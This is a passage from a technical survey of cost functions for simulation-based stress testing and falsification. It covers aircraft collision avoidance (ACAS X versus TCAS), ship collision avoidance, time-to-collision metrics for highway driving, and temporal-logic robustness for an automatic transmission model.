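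They also gave tree search and random sampling equal computing time on the two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while random sampling found none. This is good evidence for the whole method, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the distance term, because random sampling used neither the distance term nor the tree.

The three-aircraft tests produced the most useful discovery. The systems on board agree in pairs on which aircraft will climb and which will descend. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages, so they follow the same climb rate and converge without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The example in the paper had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, far higher than the densities of the other NMACs described from these tests.

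Other failures resembled the blameless crashes at the crosswalk. In some, the pilot manoeuvred hard against the advice during the five seconds before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and usually only very aggressive manoeuvres led to an NMAC.

### A cost for comparing two systems

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for such cases by running two simulations side by side, one with each system. Both simulations received the same random seeds, so the pilots' intentions were identical until the two systems gave different advice.

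The reward for ACAS X failing is R, and the reward for ACAS X missing by d₁ is −d₁. For TCAS the signs are reversed, so a failure earns −R and a miss by d₂ earns +d₂. The log-likelihoods of both simulations are then added. Leaving those out, some possible scores are:

| Outcome with ACAS X | Outcome with TCAS | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | miss by 800 ft | R + 800 |
| miss by 600 ft | miss by 3,000 ft | 2,400 |
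| NMAC | NMAC | 0 |
| miss by 600 ft | NMAC | −600 − R |

The search is meant to find runs like the first row, but that row outranks the second only if R is more than 1,600. Otherwise, the search scores higher by driving the aircraft far apart in the TCAS simulation than by causing a failure in the other simulation. The paper does not give the value of R. A tester could limit the problem by capping d₂ at 1,000 ft, since a wider miss with TCAS adds little to the comparison. A run without an NMAC in either simulation could then score at most 900, and a run with the desired outcome would score at least R + 100. Ignoring likelihood, any R above 800 would therefore rank the desired outcome higher.

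Lee and colleagues also added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate heavily against an advisory, because the developers already knew about those failures and wanted to find others. The penalty steers the search away from one kind of blameless failure without needing a full definition of fault.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches, each taking three hours on one processor, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained an NMAC. When they later reversed the roles to look for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39.

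The ten best paths from one search share a starting position and may be close variants, so it is better to compare the two systems by number of starting positions than by number of paths. The 28 ACAS X failures came from 10 starting positions and the 39 TCAS failures from 22. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 39 about 22% of the time, even if every path were independent. ACAS X also did better in random sampling of much larger sets of encounters, reducing the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54%.

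The individual encounters show each system's weaknesses. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids needless warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, the system reversed its advice, and because the pilots responded late, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the NMAC.

### Ships with one distance and two kinds of failure

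For ships, vertical distance drops out. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system against two other ships, whose routes a reinforcement learning agent alters by adding waypoints. A failure earns 0. Otherwise, each of the other ships contributes a penalty proportional to

log(1 + D − D_collision),

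where D is its final distance from the tested ship and D_collision is the distance that counts as a collision. The penalty falls to zero as D approaches D_collision, so a near miss can score almost the same as a collision. The agent also receives rewards during the run for steering towards an interception and penalties for abrupt turns. The total reward therefore has no clear threshold, and a separate check identifies the failures, as in the ACAS X tests. Sitorus and colleagues do not give a value for D_collision.

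Because of the logarithm, halving a large distance reduces the penalty by about the same amount whether the aircraft are 10 km or 1 km apart, so the agent gets useful guidance at any range. However, the 1 in the formula makes the penalty depend on the units of D. An aircraft that ends one nautical mile beyond the threshold has a penalty of log 2 = 0.7 if D is in nautical miles, but log 1,853 = 7.5 if D is in metres.

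The penalty is the average over the two ships, although a collision requires only one. If one ship ends 100 m beyond the threshold and the other 9,000 m beyond it, the average penalty is 6.86 (in metres, before scaling). If both end 900 m beyond it, the average is 6.80, so the agent is penalised less for this run than for the one with the closer approach. Using the smaller of the two distances would reverse that order. Final distance also has the same weakness as at the crosswalk, but Sitorus and colleagues partly correct for this by using the closest distance so far in some of the rewards during the run.

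In this study, the tested ship fails if it collides or if it strays too far from its route for too long, perhaps because it keeps dodging other ships. Either event is enough, whereas an NMAC requires both distances to be too small. A matching cost would therefore scale the two margins to comparable units and take the smaller rather than the larger. The distance penalty does not directly guide the search towards route deviations, and the results include only collisions.

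The best-performing agents caused collisions in an average of 67 of the 100 traffic situations on which they had trained. The tested system could respond to only one ship at a time, a known weakness, and always turned to starboard to avoid a collision. When Sitorus and colleagues changed it to turn to port, one trained agent's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After more training with both versions, the agent caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. The drop therefore reflected what the agent had learned about the original version and did not show that turning to port was safer.

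## Highway driving: minimum time-to-collision and a threshold that moves

On a highway, distance alone is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out how fast the gap is shrinking. Time-to-collision (TTC) accounts for that speed. For one car following another, TTC is the gap between their bumpers divided by the closing speed, so a 30 m gap that shrinks at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3 s. If the gap is not shrinking, the TTC is infinite, even if the cars are only 2 m apart.

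### What time adds and what it leaves out

The cars 2 m apart are the more dangerous pair by distance but the safer pair by TTC. They are travelling at equal speed and could drive on indefinitely, whereas somebody in the other pair has to act within 3 s. But TTC assumes that nobody changes speed. If the front car of the close pair brakes at 8 m/s², the TTC drops from infinity to 2.45 s within 0.1 s. If the car behind does not react, the two touch 0.71 s after the braking began, before most drivers would have reached the brake pedal.

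TTC is also unstable when the closing speed is near zero, because a tiny change in speed can change it from a minute to infinity. *hia-gat* (2026), a system for predicting conflicts on freeways, computes TTC only for pairs of vehicles closing faster than 0.5 ft/s.

For two agents that are not in the same lane, Westhofen and colleagues define TTC as the shortest time until they collide on their predicted paths, or as infinite if no collision is predicted. The prediction usually assumes constant velocity. The time of impact of 0.013 s calculated for the clipped pedestrian at the crosswalk was a TTC in this sense.

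The cost of a run is the smallest TTC at any moment in it, just as miss distance is the smallest distance.

### From one failure to a failure rate

Two studies of highway driving use this cost to estimate how often a system fails, one of the three tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish. The earlier one is by O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, and the later one by Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Both aim to estimate

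p_γ = P(f(X) ≤ γ).

X is a disturbance trajectory drawn at random from a model of ordinary traffic, f(X) is the minimum TTC of the resulting run, and γ is the threshold. In the earlier notation, f is the cost c and γ is ε.

Plain random sampling needs about 1/(p r²) runs to estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of r. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs and an error of 10%, that is 10⁸ runs, or 32 years on one machine at ten seconds per run.

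### Lowering the threshold in stages

A graded cost lets the tester estimate how often such failures occur with far fewer runs. Suppose one run in a million has a minimum TTC below 0.1 s. The tester first simulates 1,000 ordinary runs and sorts them by cost. If the worst 100 have a minimum TTC below 4 s, the probability of falling below 4 s is about 10%.

The tester then discards the other 900 runs and replaces them with copies of the worst 100. A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm changes each copy slightly, perhaps by starting one car a metre further back, and simulates it again. It rejects the change if the minimum TTC is no longer below 4 s. Otherwise, it accepts or rejects the change according to how likely the old and new versions are under the traffic model. After enough changes, the 1,000 runs are approximately a random sample of ordinary traffic in which the TTC falls below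 4 s.

The worst 10% of this new sample set the next threshold, and the process repeats:

| Stage | Threshold on minimum TTC (s) | Probability of falling below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.1³ = 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1⁶ = 0.000001 |

The multiplication is valid because every run below one threshold is also below all the earlier ones. In general, with thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ and L₀ = ∞,

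P(f(X) < γ) = P(f(X) < L₁ | f(X) < L₀) × … × P(f(X) < L_K | f(X) < L_{K−1}).

Each factor is about one in ten, which is easy to estimate. If every copy needs ten changes, the six stages take 46,000 simulations. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or about 250,000 simulations, roughly 1/400 as many as plain sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure that occurs once in 10¹² runs, the number of stages doubles, while plain sampling needs a million times as many runs.

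A cost of 0 for a collision and 1 for everything else doesn't let the threshold move in stages. All 1,000 runs in the first stage would almost certainly cost 1, so there would be no worst 10% to keep. The only available threshold would be the collision itself, and its probability of one in a million would have to be estimated in a single step instead of as a product of larger probabilities.

Like CMA-ES, staging uses only the order of the costs, but that order has to guide the search toward collisions. Suppose that most runs with a low TTC involve harmless tailgating, while the collisions come from cars that swerve in from the next lane and whose TTC is infinite until the last half second. The early stages would then keep the tailgating runs and could discard every run that was one small change away from a swerve. The estimate would usually be too low, and the output would not show the error.

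OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a page in the manual of a statistics library, traces staging to work on neutron physics by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It warns that researchers have constructed problems for which the method converges to the wrong probability. It adds that a widely used version, subset simulation, is biased because its stages reuse one another's runs, though the bias vanishes as the sample size grows. Norden and colleagues use a different version, adaptive multilevel splitting, and cite a proof that it is unbiased, which means its estimates are right on average, though the estimate from a single search could still be badly wrong.

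In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, practitioners at companies said they already use subset simulation and MCMC. They said the main difficulty is the large number of quantities that can vary in a scenario.

### Six cars on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a car under test and five others on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks on recordings of real traffic there to imitate human drivers. The random quantities included each car's starting position, direction and speed, and 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved. They tested two driving systems, one that relies mainly on laser range measurements (lidar) and one that steers by camera.

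The cross-entropy method also lowers the threshold in stages, but it does not multiply probabilities. It simulates a batch of runs, takes the worst 1%, and shifts the sampling distribution towards runs like those. After many rounds, it draws a final sample from the shifted distribution and uses importance sampling to correct for the oversampling. In runs from the learned distribution, other cars box in the tested car, and those behind it drive about 20% faster.

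For the lidar-based system, the estimated number of failures per million runs, with standard errors, was:

| γ (s) | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, final 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

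The estimated failure rate depends strongly on the threshold γ. Raising γ from 0.14 to 0.15 s multiplies the rate by 6.5, and raising it to 0.20 s multiplies it by 150.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The gain in precision in this table is smaller, and there is none at 0.20 s. At 0.15 s, the standard error is about half that of plain sampling with 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would need roughly four times as many runs to match it.

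The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 simulations (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the distribution. Plain sampling with the full 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error at all four thresholds. Learning the distribution could still be worthwhile for a tester who wants a large collection of dangerous runs to study or needs to estimate a much rarer failure.

For the camera-based system, learning took only 20,000 simulations, and the final sample had 50,000 runs. The cross-entropy estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds. At γ = 0.24 s, for example, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 per million and the plain sampling estimate was 432 ± 90 per million. Importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate if its distribution rarely reaches some kinds of failure, but we can't tell which estimate is closer to the true rate without a larger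 plain sample.

### Crashes with a TTC above zero

O'Kelly and colleagues measure TTC from the centre of the tested car to the outline of the other vehicle, so their threshold of 0.14 s does not mean an extremely narrow escape. The simulation ends when the two outlines touch, so a crash has a TTC above zero, just as it has a distance from the centre above zero. For TTC, the value at the crash depends on the closing speed as well as the direction of impact.

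To compute TTC, they draw rays outwards from the centre of the tested car. For each ray that hits another vehicle, they divide the distance along the ray by the closing speed in that direction, and they take the smallest result. As printed, this formula also gives a finite value to some passes in which the cars would never touch. Take the car from the crosswalk example, 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide:

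| Event | Contact? | TTC from the centre (s) | TTC between outlines (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into the car ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s | yes | 0.23 | 0 |
| Runs into the car ahead at a closing speed of 4 m/s | yes | 0.56 | 0 |
| Overtakes in the next lane at 10 m/s, with 0.5 m between the sides | no | 0.28 | infinite |

In the last row, a ray pointing 45° to the side is 1.98 m long when it hits the other car. The closing speed along it is 7.07 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 0.28 s. The overtaking car therefore has a lower cost than the car in the slower crash.

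Their own videos contain a similar overlap. Four crashes have minimum TTCs of 0.23, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 s, and a run without a crash also has one of 0.23 s. No threshold separates the crashes from that run, and the thresholds in their tables, 0.14 to 0.25 s, miss at least three of the crashes. They call p_γ the accident rate, but it includes some runs without accidents and leaves out some accidents.

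### OpenPilot in simulated sun and rain

Norden and colleagues measure TTC between the outlines of the vehicles, which removes this problem. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed on highways while a human supervises. In each CARLA simulation, OpenPilot drove among five other cars for up to ten seconds. A total of 426 random numbers set the weather, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour.

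With γ = 0.1 s, about one run in 10,000 was a failure. A run covers about 200 m, so Norden and colleagues convert this to one failure in 1,250 miles. They checked the estimate against about 160,000 plain runs. At this rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the check has an error of about 25%.

The failure rate per mile applies only to the traffic model used in the simulation. The model's formulas produce rain in about 42% of runs, and rain was one of the main causes of failure. The simulated OpenPilot also had no human to take over and no radar, which most cars using it have. At one failure in 1,250 miles, the 10 million miles that OpenPilot had already driven on real roads would have included about 8,000 failures.

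With the same number of simulations, staging reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with plain sampling. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures staging had found and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. They gave plain sampling extra runs to match those spent on staging, which the earlier study did not do. The gains hold only for rare events. For thresholds above 0.8 s, where more than one run in 1,000 counts as a failure, plain sampling was more efficient than staging.

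The failed runs also helped to explain what went wrong. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made too little allowance for this uncertainty and accelerated into the car.

### What a threshold above zero counts

Like clearance, TTC can't be negative, and Norden and colleagues count only runs whose minimum TTC is strictly below γ, so they need a γ above zero. Their simulator updates 20 times per second, so a threshold of 0.1 s spans two time steps, which is enough to include contacts between steps if the cars hold their velocity. They acknowledge that it also includes near misses.

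How near depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue, brakes steadily at b, and stops with a gap g to spare. When its speed is v, the remaining gap is g + v²/(2b), so

TTC = g/v + v/(2b).

During braking at a constant deceleration b, time-to-collision is smallest when the closing speed is v = √(2bg), where g is the gap left when the closing speed reaches zero. Its minimum is √(2g/b), and the run counts as a failure if this is below the threshold γ. With hard braking at 8 m/s², that means a gap of less than 4γ² metres (with γ in seconds), which is 4 cm for γ = 0.1 s, 2.6 m for 0.8 s and 9 m for 1.5 s. For this manoeuvre, the failure rate at γ = 0.1 s is therefore close to the collision rate, while the rate at γ = 1.5 s also includes many successful emergency stops.

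A truck-driving study gives an idea of the difference in practice. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial system in simulations where a car cuts in front of the truck and errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 plain runs, they found no collisions. They then trained a generative model in stages, each time keeping the 30% of runs with the smallest minimum distance. Of 300 runs drawn from the trained model, nine were collisions, and another ten had a minimum TTC below 1.5 s without a collision. Raising the threshold from contact to 1.5 s therefore doubles the number of failures. (Neither number is a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the model seeks out failures.)

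Studies of traffic conflicts customarily use a threshold of 1.5 s, according to *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors intersections with lidar. But there is no generally accepted way to choose the threshold, and *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls this choice a bottleneck for the whole field.

A tester who wants a collision rate can avoid most of the problem by adding a last factor to the product. Staging gives p_γ, the probability that the minimum TTC falls below γ = 0.1 s, and a separate collision check gives the share of those runs in which the vehicles touched. If that share is 60%, the collision rate is 0.6 × p_γ. This works as long as every collision has a minimum TTC below γ, which is true when TTC is measured between outlines but not when it is measured from the centre. Norden and colleagues do not report the share.

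### Where time-to-collision stops working

Westhofen and colleagues reviewed 43 measures of danger in traffic. They consider TTC good for when one car follows another, but poor at intersections. Two cars on crossing roads often come close to each other, but a constant-velocity model predicts a collision only if both will be in the same place at the same time.

Two cars of the size used above approach a crossing at right angles, each at 10 m/s. They collide if the centre of the second car reaches the crossing point 0.6 s after the centre of the first, but miss if it arrives 0.7 s after. When they miss, the TTC is infinite throughout the run, the same as on an empty road, even though the first car leaves the shared patch of road only 0.07 s before the second enters it. Traffic researchers call this interval the post-encroachment time. With it as the cost, the run would rank as a very near miss.

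Minimum TTC can still separate collisions from safe runs at an intersection, because it falls to zero just before contact. But it gives the search less guidance, because so many safe runs have the same infinite cost. For an unprotected left turn, Westhofen and colleagues rejected TTC and several measures based on it, and kept post-encroachment time among the suitable ones. They based these ratings largely on expert judgement and call for experiments to test them.

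They also found that small changes can make such measures jump. Time-to-brake, the time left before a driver must brake to avoid a collision, becomes infinite if a slight turn by the other car removes the predicted collision, even though the danger has hardly changed. The right threshold also depends on its use. One study used a time-to-brake of 0.4 s to decide whether braking was still an option, but a search through a large set of recordings could miss many dangerous scenes with the same value.

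Pedestrians are harder still, because they can stop or turn almost instantly. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* that time-based measures need a separately chosen threshold, whereas many distance-based ones, such as RSS safe distances, include one. They tested TTC with a 3 s threshold on simulated traffic. When it marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. It found 8% of critical road users of all types.

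A higher threshold might find more of them, but no finite threshold can find a pedestrian whose TTC is infinite. Gamerdinger and colleagues judged each moment separately instead of taking the minimum over a run, and they labelled road users as critical partly by whether they could reach the car's path, even if no collision followed. The 3% therefore does not mean that TTC would miss 97% of collisions. They also used TTC itself to create some of the labels, which may have inflated its 99%.

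## An automatic transmission: cost functions derived from temporal logic

In the cases so far, someone had to design a cost by hand to match the requirement, such as the larger of two scaled distances for the aircraft. With temporal logic, an engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and fixed rules turn the formula into a cost whose sign shows whether the requirement is met. The simulated automatic transmission in the ARCH-COMP competition has long been a standard test of such costs.

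The disturbance trajectory consists of the driver's throttle, from 0 to 100, and brake, from 0 to 325. The driver may press both at once. The simulation returns the car's speed v, the engine speed ω in revolutions per minute (rpm), and the gear, from 1 to 4. The results below use the stricter of the competition's two versions, in which the inputs are constant for at least five seconds at a time, so a 33-second run depends on at most 14 numbers.

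### Requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds requirements from comparisons such as v < 120. It joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators with time limits. "Always[0,20]" means at every moment of the next 20 seconds, and "eventually[0,20]" means at one moment at least. Four of the competition's requirements for the transmission are:

| Name | Requirement | Formula |
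|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | always[0,20] (v < 120) |
| AT2 | Engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | always[0,10] (ω < 4750) |
| AT51 | After shifting into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | always[0,30] (shift into first → always[0,2.5] first gear), slightly simplified |
| AT6a | If engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 35 for the first 4 s | always[0,30] (ω < 3000) → always[0,4] (v < 35) |

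The arrow means "if … then". AT6b and AT6c have the same form as AT6a, but AT6b has a speed limit of 50 for the first 8 seconds and AT6c has a limit of 65 for the first 20. To violate AT6a, the driver has to reach a speed of 35 within four seconds while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm for all 30 seconds.

### From a formula to a number

The rules for robustness start from the comparisons and work outwards:

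| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| v < 120 | 120 − v |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always[a,b] A | the smallest robustness of A between times a and b |
| eventually[a,b] A | the largest robustness of A between times a and b |

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is max(−ρ(A), ρ(B)). The operator "A until B" requires B to happen at some moment and A to hold until then. Each possible moment has a value, which is the smaller of B's robustness at that moment and A's lowest robustness before it. The robustness of "A until B" is the largest of these values.

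For AT1, the rules give the cost used in the first section, 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds. For the requirement that two aircraft always be at least 500 ft apart horizontally or 100 ft apart vertically, the rules give the smallest value of max(h − 500, v − 100) over the run, where h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet.

The sign of the robustness value shows whether the formula is true, because every rule for computing the value keeps the sign correct. A comparison is true if its margin is positive and false if it is negative. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, which matches "and". The larger is positive if at least one is, which matches "or". Changing the sign matches "not". "Always" and "eventually" are "and" and "or", respectively, applied over many moments.

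A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether a drive satisfies the formula, as with the cruise control at exactly its speed limit. A top speed of 120 violates "v < 120" and satisfies "v ≤ 120", but both formulas have a robustness of zero. This rarely matters in practice, since a slightly faster drive would have negative robustness.

The gear causes a bigger difficulty because it has no margin, since being in second gear does not count as being nearly in first. Some tools give "the car is in first gear" a robustness of +1 when true and −1 when false, while others use plus and minus infinity. Either way, the cost for AT51 has only two values. It separates violations from safe runs perfectly but gives the search no guidance, like the 0/1 cost in the first section.

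How an engineer writes the formula also affects the cost. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes a translator to STL for requirements drawn as diagrams in Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems. A diagram often contains a switch that requires B if A holds and C otherwise. One translation is "(A and B) or (not A and C)", and another is "(if A then B) and (if not A then C)". They are logically equivalent, but if A has a robustness of 1 and B and C each have 5, the first gives 1 and the second gives 5. If the translator instead treats the diagram's final true-or-false output as a signal, the verdict is the same but the cost has only two values.

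Eddeland and colleagues used the translator on 94 requirements for two models at Volvo Cars, one of an electric motor and one of a battery. Each model has more than 18,000 blocks, compared with 69 in their version of the transmission model. Writing a cost function by hand for each requirement would have been slow.

### The scale problem

Suppose that in one run the engine speed peaks at 4,200 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 30 in the first four seconds. For AT6a, the first part, "engine speed stays below 3,000", has a robustness of 3,000 − 4,200 = −1,200. The second part, "speed stays below 35", has a robustness of 5. The whole formula therefore has a robustness of

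max(1200, 5) = 1200.

The cost contains no information about speed. If the car reached 34 instead of 30, the robustness would still be 1,200. The engine's excess would have to fall from 1,200 rpm to below 5 before the speed margin of 5 had any effect.

This is known as the scale problem, and it arises because robustness compares signals in different units, one of which has much larger numerical values than the other. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the problem 60 times worse without changing the car or the requirement. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) states that most industrial requirements demand a countermeasure whenever some trigger occurs, so they contain an "if … then" that can cause the same problem.

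The table shows the cost of five invented runs under the standard rules and two of the proposed repairs:

| Peak engine speed (rpm) | Top speed in first 4 s | AT6a | Standard robustness | Normalised | Additive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 30 | satisfied | 1,200 | 0.24 | 1,205 |
| 4,200 | 34 | satisfied | 1,200 | 0.24 | 1,201 |
| 3,900 | 15 | satisfied | 900 | 0.18 | 920 |
| 2,900 | 33 | satisfied | 2 | 0.013 | 2 |
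| 2,900 | 36 | violated | −1 | −0.007 | −0.99 |

Under the standard rules, the third run looks better than the second, although the car is much slower in the third. The search tends to ease off the throttle to bring the engine speed down, which also slows the car. The cost rewards going faster only after the engine speed has fallen below 3,000 rpm.

### Normalising the margins

The obvious fix is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. The table uses assumed ranges of 5,000 rpm for engine speed and 150 for vehicle speed. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a margin's sign, so the verdicts stay the same.

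But the cost still depends only on the larger term. In the first two runs, the engine's excess is 0.24 of its range and the speed margin is at most 0.033, so speed doesn't affect the cost. When the speed margin is 5, speed now affects the cost once the engine's excess falls below 167 rpm, instead of 5 rpm. This improvement depends on someone choosing good ranges.

Putting signals on similar scales can even make the search worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a transmission requirement with two limits, that speed stay below a limit between 133 and 137 and engine speed stay below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. They multiplied the speed signal and its limit by various factors and ran 30 searches for each of the five speed limits. The table gives the average number of successful searches out of 30. The last column is for their own method, described below:

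| Speed multiplied by | Standard robustness | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying vehicle speed by 10 normalises the two signals to comparable sizes, but the search then almost always fails. The requirement joins its parts with "and", so the cost is the smaller margin. With a factor of 10, that is usually the engine-speed margin, and the search is directed towards engine speeds above 4,780 rpm, which this model cannot reach. A factor of 0.01 works best because the vehicle-speed margin is then nearly always the smaller one. To choose that factor, a tester would need to know in advance which limit the car can break.

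### Working on one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two margins by treating each part of the formula as a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. Playing a machine means trying to lower the robustness of the corresponding part of the formula.

The reward is the fraction by which the search has lowered that part's robustness from its highest value, so the units cancel. Reducing a speed margin from 50 to 5 gives a reward of 0.9, and reducing an engine speed margin from 1,200 to 900 gives 0.25. The better version of the method adds a bonus for parts it has rarely tried, much as tree search did in the crosswalk example.

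When two requirements are joined by "and", a run that violates either one violates the whole, so a negative value for the chosen part proves a violation. A positive value does not prove that the run is safe, because the run may violate the other part. As printed, the algorithm checks only the chosen part, so it could miss a counterexample it had already simulated. Computing the standard robustness of each run as well would fix this with little extra computation.

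A rule with two parts joined by "or" is violated only when both parts are false at the same moment. The method therefore measures the chosen part only at times when the other is false. For example, suppose the rule is that speed must exceed 20 whenever engine speed is above 4,000 rpm. If the engine is above 4,000 rpm only from second 12 to second 15, the method takes the lowest speed margin within those three seconds. Unless the result is zero, its sign shows whether the rule was satisfied or violated. But if the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the method has nothing to measure and the search gets no guidance.

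Without artificial scaling, the method also had a higher average success rate than standard robustness for all 11 requirements tested, which came in 60 variants and covered the transmission and two other models. The largest gain was for the requirement with two limits, where the average rose from 14.1 to 28.2 successes out of 30. The smallest was for a requirement about gears, where it rose from 29.4 to 30. Part of the improvement may come from trying both parts of the formula more evenly rather than from removing the scale problem.

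AT6a does not have the form this method needs, because its two parts cover different time intervals. ForeSee, a competition tool from the same research group, extends the idea to more complicated formulas. It uses tree search to choose which part of the formula to work on, computes a number for that part, and evaluates the others only as true or false.

### Letting every part count

Eddeland and colleagues change the rules for combining margins. In their system, called Valued Booleans, each formula has a truth value and a separate robustness that is never negative. Ordinary logic determines the truth value, so the verdict is exact even when the robustness is zero.

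Their additive rules combine two true parts with robustness x and y as follows:

- A or B has a robustness of x + y.
- A and B has a robustness of 1/(1/x + 1/y).

The second formula also gives the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel. It weights the smaller number more heavily, but changing either number changes the result.

The last column of the table of five runs uses the additive "or" and leaves the other rules unchanged (a minus sign marks a false formula). Raising the car's speed from 30 to 34 now lowers the cost from 1,205 to 1,201. The search can detect this change, but the scale problem remains in a milder form because one unit of speed counts the same as one rpm. The additive rule for "if … then" includes a constant k that multiplies the robustness of the first part. With k = 0.01, the cost would be 12 + 5 = 17 for the first run and 12 + 1 = 13 for the second, but someone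 has to choose k, which amounts to choosing a scale.

The additive "always" applies the same idea over time. If a formula holds throughout, its robustness is 1 divided by the integral of 1/margin. Three invented 30-second runs show the advantage and the drawback:

| Margin during the run | Standard "always" | Additive "always" |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with one second at 1 | 1 | 0.094 |
| 3, with two separate seconds at 1 | 1 | 0.088 |
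| 6, with one second at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.146 |

The additive rule ranks the run with two near misses as less safe than the run with one, which the standard rule cannot do. But it ranks the third run as the safest, although that run came closest to a violation, because its margin was large the rest of the time. Under the additive rule, writing a true requirement twice, joined by "and", also halves its robustness.

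Eddeland and colleagues compared three cost functions: the standard one, the additive one, and a constant that was 100 for every safe run and −100 for every violation. They used simulated annealing with at most 1,000 runs per search. Of eight requirements for the transmission, they name four where the additive cost was clearly better and two where the standard cost was. The standard cost also did better on two requirements for an engine's fuel control. For several requirements, either the standard or the additive cost did no better than the constant, and so had no benefit over random testing.

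Both costs hinder the search in one specially constructed system. It has two inputs, u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output must not be negative. If both inputs exceed a threshold, the output is −2(u₁ + u₂) − 5, which is a violation. Otherwise it is 2((u₁ + 1)² + (u₂ + 1)²). With a threshold of 0.9, the output is about 14 when both inputs are just below the threshold and 4 when both are zero. A search that lowers the cost therefore moves the inputs towards zero, away from every failure. The sign of the cost still correctly identifies failures, but a random search finds them more easily.

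Eddeland and colleagues mention other proposals that average the robustness over a time interval instead of taking the minimum. A plain average can be positive even when the run violates the requirement. If the car is 30 below its speed limit for 19 seconds and 2 above it for one second, the run violates AT1, but the average margin is (19 × 30 − 2)/20 = 28.4. A tester can still use the average to guide the search, but has to check each run with the standard rules.

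With smooth approximations of the minimums and maximums, the sign of the cost also no longer reliably shows whether a run is a counterexample. For AT1, some safe runs would get a negative cost, as with the smooth minimum distance in the crosswalk example.

In AT6a, the smooth value can be too low or too high because the formula contains both minimums and maximums. With samples every 0.01 seconds and a sharpness of k, it can be up to 6.0/k below the true robustness or up to 8.7/k above it. Its sign alone therefore doesn't show whether a run is safe. A run is certain to be a violation only if the smooth value is below −6.0/k, and certain to be safe only if it is above 8.7/k.

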